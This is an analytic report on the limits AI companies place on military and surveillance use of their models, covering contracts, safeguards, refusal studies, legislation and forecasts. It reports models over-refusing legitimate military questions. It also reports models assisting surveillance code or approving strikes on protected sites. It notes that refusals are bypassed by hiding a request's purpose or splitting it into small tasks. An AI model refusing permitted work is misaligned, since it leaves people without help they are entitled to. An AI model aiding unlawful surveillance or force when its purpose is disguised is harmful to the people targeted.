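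Large language models small enough to run on a device are also still poor at this work. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on a gaming laptop, as a stand-in for battlefield hardware, and gave them 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The models averaged between 17 and 31 seconds per decision, against a limit of five. Even in their best configuration, they gave legally compliant recommendations in fewer than 40% of the cases that tested a legal constraint. OpenAI therefore does withhold something useful by keeping its most capable models off devices.

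The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether a human decides on each target, not on where the computer is. For example, a drone could circle a town and send pictures to a model in a data centre. If the model picks out a parked vehicle and returns its position, and the drone attacks without anyone approving the strike, the attack is autonomous even though it was directed from the cloud.

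A missile aimed at a fixed target needs even less on board, only a navigation system. A remote model could read intelligence reports overnight, choose 40 buildings and pass the coordinates to software that launches the missiles. The strike would be autonomous unless a person reviewed the targets before launch. A remote model could also set the search area and target type for a drone, whose simpler onboard software would then find the vehicles.

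*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise human decision-makers, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents with the authority to act. All of them can run in the cloud. The customer largely determines which kind it has by what it connects the model to, and the developer may see only that the model sent coordinates to another program.

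Cloud hosting therefore makes some weapons impractical and gives OpenAI a chance to notice and block others. It doesn't make autonomous weapons impossible, although OpenAI's statement implies that it does.

The restriction also covers only the models in the agreement. OpenAI has published gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that anyone can download, and EdgeRunner AI, which builds models for the military, has already adapted it for military use. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapted model. OpenAI cannot monitor or recall a downloaded model.

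### Cleared staff

OpenAI also relies on people. It sends engineers with security clearances to work with the government, and says that cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". An engineer in a command centre can learn things that a classifier can't detect, such as whether officers really check the targets a model proposes.

Even staff with clearances normally see only the projects they need to know about, so an engineer helping one headquarters with logistics may know nothing about a surveillance project in the same building. The government can also withdraw a clearance or end someone's access to a site.

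An engineer who saw a breach could not discuss it freely with colleagues who lack clearances, perhaps including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. Telling the press could be a crime. The engineer's main job is also to help the customer use the product. The Brennan Center notes that companies are taking on a larger role in testing and overseeing military technologies in which they have a financial stake.

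How much authority OpenAI's staff have is unknown, because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the contract.

### The model's own refusals

Unlike the other safeguards, refusal works without a connection to the developer. It is trained into the model, so it works on a sealed network and applies to every request. But the model's information about a request is limited to the conversation and any files it can read. A user who leaves out the purpose of a task may get help the model would otherwise have refused.

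Whoever trains the next version of the model can weaken this safeguard, and the customer can ask them to. In the disputed document that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI says it rejected the phrase.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". The Pentagon may only have wanted a model that answers the many questions that soldiers have good reason to ask and public models refuse. OpenAI says that it does not supply the Pentagon with "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, but it could keep to that and still supply a model that refuses very little.

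Altman told employees that the government would not force OpenAI to override a refusal, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks*. The published contract excerpts contain no such promise.

### How often models refuse military requests

Several studies in 2026 measured refusals, and their results differ widely. FitzGerald and colleagues, who work for EdgeRunner, had US Army veterans write 221 questions that soldiers commonly have and that an AI model might consider unsafe, then put them to 31 public models. The share of questions answered ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1. EdgeRunner sells military models, so it benefits if ordinary ones look unsuitable, and the researchers chose questions that models were likely to refuse. Still, the test shows that current safety training blocks a good deal of legitimate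 military work.

Li and colleagues instead asked nine models to recommend a course of action in combat scenarios, and the models refused far less often. The table compares models from the six developers that appear in both studies.

| Developer | Refused, of 221 questions chosen as likely to cause refusals (FitzGerald and colleagues) | Refused, of 136 combat scenarios (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
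| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 95.2% | GPT-5.4 Pro: 18.4% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 32B: 64.6% | Qwen3.5-397B: 2.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 60.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 10.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 52.5% | Llama 4 Maverick: 5.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 45.1% | Claude Opus 4.6: 8.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1: 25.8% | V3.2: 4.4% |

Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate differs tenfold between the two columns. Most of the gap must come from the questions and the scoring, so neither column gives a general refusal rate for military work.

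Wording can also affect whether a model refuses. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, after screening out violent language. The models refused less than 2% of the time. These refusals often involved terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent", which suggests that the models were reacting to words more than to the purpose of the question.

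Li and colleagues found a similar weakness. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable. Refusing more often didn't make a model more law-abiding either. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6 but scored lower on following the law.

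### How often models refuse surveillance requests

Hussain tested ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026 with 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%). It answered six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as a network of cameras covering a city. In one case it declined to help a government suppress dissidents, then described how a system for doing so would identify protest organisers. Hussain designed the requests to show what kinds of help are possible, so 60% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps in general.

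Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* found much firmer refusals when the purpose was obvious. In March 2026, he tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods, including mass surveillance and the persecution of critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Some of Hussain's requests could have come from an ordinary engineer, which may explain why ChatGPT did so much worse in her study than in Hall's.

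Hall then asked the models for routine changes to software whose authoritarian purpose was clear from its code, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In a rare refusal, Claude declined to improve code that identified political dissidents. AI models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human ratings.

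The coding result matters most for a government customer. If an agency wanted to monitor protesters, its engineers would probably ask a chatbot for help with one small task at a time, such as speeding up a search or repairing a database connection, without stating the purpose.

All of these studies tested public models. The Pentagon uses versions and settings that outsiders cannot test, and Anthropic has said that its government models refuse less when handling classified material.

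### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal later reported that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Claude's role in the operation is not publicly known and may have been as routine as summarising documents.

An Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether the raid had involved Claude, according to Scientific American, citing Axios. The question alarmed Pentagon officials, who took it as a sign that Anthropic might object to how the military used its product. Anthropic disputed that it had meant to express disapproval of any operation. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". The D.C. Circuit later counted the episode against the company.

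Nothing public suggests that the raid crossed either of Anthropic's red lines. It took place abroad, and human commanders directed it. But a company that can't see its customer's requests has to ask how the customer is using its model. The Pentagon treated that question as a threat, so other suppliers may decide it is safer not to ask.

On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike killed 120 schoolchildren, Biddle writes. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the strike had involved Anthropic's tools, he said he did not know. According to Hussain, investigations into the strike, which hit a school in the town of Minab, reported that the military's Maven Smart System included a language model for searching and summarising intelligence reports. The investigations don't establish that the model contributed to the choice of target. Without records from inside the military, Anthropic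 could neither confirm nor rule out that it did.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's experience in 2025 shows that a supplier can stop a military customer's forbidden use once it knows enough about it. On 6 August that year the Guardian, working with journalists in Israel, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The journalists relied partly on sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

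Microsoft had not found this itself. In May it had announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it commissioned a new review by outside lawyers. To protect the customer's privacy, the reviewers did not look at the stored calls. They worked from Microsoft's own business records, including the unit's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, and found evidence supporting parts of the report.

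On 25 September Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for the unit but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Dutch data centre in August, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The unit lost Microsoft as a supplier of those services but could continue the surveillance elsewhere.

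Microsoft could at least check a journalist's report against its billing records. If the use took place on a classified American network, a journalist would have more trouble finding sources, and a developer whose model ran on another company's cloud might have no billing records to check.

### Is a supplier that can enforce its limits a danger?

The Pentagon argues that a supplier with the power to stop a forbidden use can also stop a lawful one, perhaps in the middle of a battle. The studies of refusals give this argument some support. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that soldiers must understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, yet GPT-5.2 refused nearly all of the veterans' questions. Johns and colleagues found few refusals but warned that these tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may attack or how they must treat detainees. If a model rejects a question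 because it contains the word "engage", an officer may lose time the unit needs.

Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. She objects to private companies setting the guardrails on a state's use of force, because she thinks the state is obliged to set them.

However, removing refusals would not make the models follow the law. The three small models that Li and colleagues tested refused at most 1.5% of the scenarios, yet they often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without recognising that these were protected. A dependable model for a commander must answer legitimate questions and also recognise unlawful orders, and a minimal refusal rate provides only the first.

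The Pentagon's choice of suppliers also weakens its argument. Days before it declared Anthropic a danger to operations, it signed with OpenAI, which advertised far more control over its models than Anthropic had. If technical control were the main worry, OpenAI should have alarmed officials more. They may have felt safer with OpenAI because its contract ties its limits largely to the government's own laws and policies, which gives it fewer grounds for using that control.

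Some means of enforcement pose much greater risks to military operations than others. A classifier that blocks requests or a remote shutoff switch can interrupt an attack, but a cleared reviewer who reads the logs a week later can't. The Pentagon could let developers inspect records of how it uses their models, without the power to block anything and after a delay long enough to protect operations. A developer would learn of a breach too late to prevent it, but would no longer depend on newspapers or a partner's answer to find out. None of the published contract terms gives a developer the right to inspect these records.

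## Are governments writing these limits into law?

No US statute yet forbids fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance with AI. Such a law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used, even if that supplier couldn't see what its model was doing. If the developers dropped their limits, the main rule on such weapons would be Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Only general privacy and intelligence laws would restrict surveillance, and agencies interpret those laws as letting them buy Americans' data. Several senators introduced bills in 2026 to change this, and a Senate committee put much of their content into the annual defence bill.

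### The Senate bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It would ban three Pentagon uses of AI: launching nuclear weapons, killing with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and monitoring people in the United States without a legal basis specific to each person. According to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), militaries must keep some decisions under human control "regardless of the merits" of AI. But the bill's waiver would let the defense secretary personally approve an autonomous weapon in "extraordinary circumstances" if it made no more errors than a trained human. Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* lists no action on the bill since the day Slotkin introduced it.

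Other Democrats followed in May and June. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI for surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. It would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*. Senator Mark Kelly focused on how engineers design and test weapons, to preserve "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

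The bill that most influenced the committee came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee and Armed Services Committee. According to the *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026), it requires a manual override until a system is about as reliable as a crewed one, and prohibits using military AI for mass surveillance of anyone in the United States.

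Both the Slotkin and the Coons–Reed bills would relax a rule for machines that perform as well as people. Amodei's reasoning on weapons is similar, but Anthropic has not named a benchmark as the bills do.

Even a clear benchmark can hide poor performance in some conditions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%. Suppose a later version scored 90% in clear weather and still 30% in snow. If one test in 20 took place in snow, its average would be 87%, above the analysts' score, but it would still fail to identify most tanks in snow.

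### The defence authorisation act

Bills like these seldom pass on their own. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy for the coming year, almost always passes, so senators try to add their proposals to it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version for fiscal 2027 largely follows the Coons–Reed text. It also includes Kelly's phrase about human responsibility, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The Republican majority accepted these provisions, and the committee approved the whole bill 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

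Under section 1647, commanders and operators must understand the circumstances in which they are using the weapon and be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". The committee banned the same three uses as Slotkin and dropped her waiver.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the proposed ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's directive already uses nearly the same words, so this part would mostly turn the department's standard into law. The requirement that a person be able to intervene goes further, because the directive allows weapons that need no human involvement after release.

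No bill sets a minimum time for human review. Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that the government version of Grok contributed to work in Maven during the war with Iran. That work sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Several teams presumably shared the job, but section 1647 contains no standard an inspector could use to judge whether any of them had enough time. Liang notes that the Pentagon office that would test the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

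The surveillance ban covers using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. On that wording, a Pentagon office could not ask a model to list a city's regular protesters, even using phone records it had bought. A foreign student in the country would have the same protection as a citizen. However, Just Security describes the ban as covering "certain domestic surveillance activities", and Liang considers it less specific than the rival bills. It would also bind only the Pentagon, so it would not restrict the FBI or the immigration agencies.

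The House version leaves much more to the Pentagon. Its section 1524 would order the department to update Directive 3000.09 and cover human responsibility, testing and human intervention, but would not specify the rules. It would also extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including software that ranks targets, which can fall outside the directive today. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* that the House draft did nothing to strengthen requirements for human control.

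By 15 October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 23 July, senators had withdrawn a motion to begin debating their version, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits.

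House and Senate negotiators write the final text and can drop any provision. Congress usually passes that text in December or January. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Orders that push the other way

While Congress debated limits, the administration worked to remove them from contracts. Hegseth's January instruction on "any lawful use" covers the Pentagon's AI purchases. The White House memorandum of 5 June also covers the intelligence agencies and others doing national security work. It requires them, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including subcontractors. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year.

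Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower, since it objects to a supplier's "capability to prevent use of" a system that troops depend on.

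A contract term like Anthropic's gives a supplier grounds for a legal complaint, which may not amount to that capability. A filter that the supplier controls, like OpenAI's, seems much closer to it.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the replacement only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The president could make this change without a vote in Congress.

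The Pentagon had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. The update could loosen or tighten the policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing procedures for AI. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the review process to much of the software it does not now cover.

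Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous machines. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that schedules the command to begin operating in October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation the Pentagon wants.

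Congress must authorise a new combatant command, which gives lawmakers a chance to attach conditions. The Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems and also regulate autonomous weapons.

### The Senate text against Anthropic's contract term

The table shows how the Senate text and Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare", as Amodei explained it, apply to the drone swarm that picks its own targets within a commander's limits on area and time.

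| | Senate defence bill | Anthropic's former term |
|---|---|---|
| The commander can watch the swarm and stop it | Probably allowed, after testing and review | Allowed on Amodei's explanation |
| The enemy has jammed the radio link | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene | Banned |
| AI covered | Whatever the Pentagon uses, including downloaded models | Claude only |
| Who can change it | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The company and the Pentagon together |

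On autonomous weapons, Anthropic's term is stricter than the Senate text. In the jamming case, the Pentagon could argue under the Senate text that it had designed the swarm to allow intervention, and that the time limit would end the attack anyway. Anthropic's term leaves little room for that argument. On surveillance, the Senate's wording seems stricter, since it protects individuals as well as the population as a whole and covers foreigners in the country.

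The Senate text, if enacted, would be much harder to change than a company's terms. The Pentagon escaped Anthropic's term within months by moving to other suppliers, but a statute would still apply after such a move. But Congress can amend the law in any year's defence bill, and officials could interpret "appropriate" more loosely without any amendment.

The Senate text could also strengthen OpenAI's February clause, because a legal duty to keep someone able to intervene would arguably count as a rule that "requires human control".

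The two companies' public arguments in February pointed to different remedies. Amodei complained that the law lags behind AI, which is a reason for Congress to act, though his statement did not endorse a particular bill. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. That would spread the limits faster than legislation could, but the parties could later renegotiate the terms in private.

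### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live face recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. Officers normally need prior approval for these uses from a judge or an independent authority. The Act also bans anyone from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a list of protesters compiled from phone locations involves no biometric data, so Europe's data protection laws would matter more.

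The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for excluding military and national security uses: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for rules on lethal force. If police use a system built for an army, the Act applies to that use.

British military policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO policy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for military professionals. Like the Pentagon's standard, both leave commanders to decide what is appropriate.

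No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one in Geneva for about a decade, under a 1980 convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The expert group there works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. The United States and Russia have both opposed a binding treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any new protocol to the convention would bind only the countries that ratified it.

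## How long are the remaining limits likely to last?

Congress has not written either limit into law, so each lasts only as long as a company is willing to keep it. Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance has the best chance of surviving the next two years, and its ban on fully autonomous weapons probably has the worst. The weapons ban is the strictest of its kind, but Anthropic's main reason for it is that today's models are unreliable.

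### How long earlier bans lasted

Google, OpenAI and Meta each dropped or narrowed a ban on military work, but Amazon and Microsoft have kept their limits on face recognition for American police.

| Ban | How long it lasted | What happened beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | June 2018 to February 2025, 6 years and 8 months | Google won part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract |
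| OpenAI's ban on military use | Until January 2024, at most about 3.5 years | The Pentagon reportedly used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama, for US agencies | July 2023 to November 2024, 16 months | Press reports that Chinese military researchers had adapted a Llama model |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on face recognition for US police | From June 2020, still in force in 2025 | Neither company has lifted its limit |

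The OpenAI figure assumes that the ban was no older than the company's first sales of access to its models, in 2020.

Google's military business grew for years before the company deleted its pledge. The Next Web dates the cloud contract to December 2022, more than two years before the deletion. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as its reason. Ten months after the deletion, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini chatbot.

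The limits on face recognition probably lasted longer because they cost the companies little. Each covers one kind of product and one kind of customer, and the two companies stopped those sales within days of each other, so neither lost the business to the other.

The five bans were in force for a total of about 21.5 years, and companies dropped or narrowed three of them. At that rate, if the risk is the same every year, a ban has a 76% chance of lasting another two years. Leaving out the two bans on face recognition lowers the chance to 59%. These percentages are only a starting point, because there are very few cases and the government was not threatening to exclude any of these companies.

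Anthropic has already kept its two limits under greater pressure, both when the Pentagon threatened to exclude it and after the Pentagon did so. By then, though, it had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military users, much as other developers had dropped theirs.

### Reasons that could expire

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability, so it weakens as models improve, while its objection to mass domestic surveillance grows stronger. A commenter on a forum copy of Anthropic's February statement called the weapons limit "not wrong but early" and predicted that Anthropic would happily power such weapons once models were good enough. That prediction may be too confident, because Anthropic also asked for oversight and guardrails, which a more accurate model would not provide by itself.

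In its July principles, OpenAI bases its list of unsupported uses on its "current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks, and safeguards". That qualification applies to both surveillance and weapons, but it leaves more room for change on weapons, because OpenAI's argument against mass domestic surveillance is about democratic accountability, which does not depend on how well a model works. OpenAI also attributes its change of approach partly to "the global threat environment", so it could cite a more dangerous world, as well as better technology, as a reason for the next revision.

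Google has not given a comparable explanation for the limits in its Pentagon contract. The technical part of those limits could be removed at any time, because the company must help adjust its filters when the government asks.

The contracts will also end. Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 was to run for two years. If the agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI have the same term, the Pentagon will have to renew or replace them around the middle of 2027. Hegseth's instruction to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract took effect after the companies signed the original agreements, but it will apply to the next ones unless he withdraws it.

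### What refusing costs

The contract that Anthropic put at risk was small for a company of its size. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, slightly more than one day's revenue. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Anthropic says it had already given up more under another policy, losing "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

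But the contract is a poor measure of the total cost, which Anthropic forecast would be in the billions for 2026. Military budgets for AI are also growing. The Project Maven contract that Google let expire after the 2018 protests was worth a few million dollars. Palantir took over the work, and its Maven investment since then totals $13 billion, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for fiscal 2027.

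A developer with a strict weapons limit may give up some of that money. The cost of a surveillance limit is harder to see, because the Pentagon says it does not want to carry out mass domestic surveillance, so it can hardly offer large contracts for it.

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to refuse the Pentagon, and the next company to refuse will be easier to replace than Anthropic was. Replacing Claude took months, but by September the Pentagon had begun to deploy versions of rival models tuned for military use, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

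Executives who want to accept the Pentagon's terms can also point to their competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, noted in May that Google could defend its deal by saying that others had signed similar ones and that refusing carried legal and business risks. In September, the D.C. Circuit strengthened that defence by upholding the Pentagon's exclusion of a company that had refused.

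Anthropic can still raise money despite its exclusion. Google itself is investing up to $40 billion in the company, according to The Next Web.

### Staff protests

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic. The letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asked the companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees had separately written to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same red lines.

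The open letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, also filed in a personal capacity a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

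More than 580 Google employees, including more than 20 directors or vice presidents, signed the April letter against classified work. About a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The signatories argued that "trust us" would be the only guardrail on sealed networks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

Google signed the deal. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with roughly 4,000 on the 2018 petition against Project Maven.

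Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said protest is now harder because layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees' bargaining position, and because Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it.

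In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind in Britain, 98% backed a bid for union recognition (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). They want Google to restore its 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted to unionise. A right to refuse could make it harder to staff a weapons project even if Google never restored the pledge.

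So far, protest has improved the terms of a deal but has not stopped one. OpenAI added its clause on purchased data within days, after employees, customers and lawyers who had read its published text complained. Google published no text, so its critics had fewer specific terms to dispute.

### Public opinion and customers

Americans support the limits more strongly than they support a company's right to impose them. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted in early March for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously, and 24% said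 it should.

Americans divide by party over who should decide how the military uses AI. In March, YouGov (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools or the military should be able to use them however it wants. Americans favoured the companies by 44% to 25%, but Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 47% to 31%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Republican opinion probably matters most to the present administration, and it gives the administration little reason to back down.

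Surveillance is a partial exception. The advocacy group Demand Progress reported that, in a poll it commissioned from Data for Progress, 66% of voters, including 52% of Republicans, opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. A smaller majority, 53%, opposed forced access for military operations.

Poll results depend heavily on the question, and advocacy groups choose questions that serve their aims. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in March about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", without mentioning citizens, and found 45% in favour and 44% against. On AI selecting military targets, 51% were opposed and 36% in favour, but Republicans approved by 56% to 27%.

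Rivalry with other countries increases Americans' support for autonomous weapons. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% supported American development and 32% opposed it.

Opposition to autonomous killing extends beyond the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and Germany. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people who saw AI as generally beneficial were more willing to accept its military uses, so support could grow as the technology becomes familiar.

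The public has also paid little attention to the dispute. In Morning Consult's February poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that by September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. These results support setting the limits by law more than leaving them to chief executives.

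Customers reacted quickly in the spring. After Anthropic refused, Claude became the top free app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to the news summary site Briefly. OpenAI's deal led to boycotts of ChatGPT. Consumers can switch chatbots in minutes, so a developer known for its limits risks losing customers immediately if it drops them openly. But download rankings soon change, and Google's deal two months later attracted much less attention.

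### What could break or entrench the limits

If the full D.C. Circuit rehears Anthropic's case, as Morse forecast in November, and reverses the panel, any supplier could refuse a new term with less fear of being excluded. The Pentagon could still buy from someone else, so even a complete win for Anthropic would not put its limits back into a contract.

A new Pentagon contract may threaten Anthropic's limits more than continued exclusion would. Anthropic has already lost nearly all its classified work for the Pentagon, so it has little more to lose by keeping its position. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's newest model badly enough, both sides would have a reason to look for weaker wording, perhaps something like Google's "without appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic's public policy would allow it to sign such a contract.

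The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, too late to affect the next two years unless the current president leaves office early. The new president could withdraw the orders against suppliers' limits as quickly as Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum. A developer that keeps its limits until then might find the government more willing to accept them, though a new administration may also want to keep the broader terms.

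If the Pentagon were proved to have broken a limit, its supplier would have to decide whether to enforce it. Suspending the service would make OpenAI's other promises more believable, but if the company did nothing, the wording might survive and few customers or officials would take it seriously.

War would put the most pressure on the weapons limits. The war with Iran did not lead Anthropic to drop its ban. A war against an enemy that used fully autonomous weapons effectively would be a harder test, because that is the situation in Gallup's second question. The government might also revive its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

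If Congress kept the Senate's provisions in the defence bill, the Pentagon would have to follow them even if a company dropped its own rule.

### A ranking for the next two years

A limit counts as surviving if the company still rules out at least as much in December 2028 as it does now. The percentages are rough judgments based on the record of earlier bans and adjusted for the pressures on each limit.

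1. **Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance, about 85%.** Anthropic has already paid to keep it, its reason grows stronger as models improve, and the public broadly agrees with it. The likeliest way to lose it is a new contract with a narrower definition of surveillance.
2. **OpenAI's limit on domestic surveillance, about 70%.** The Pentagon has accepted written terms that cover purchased data, and removing them would probably revive the protests of March. But the contract will come up for renewal, and the government could keep an amendment secret.
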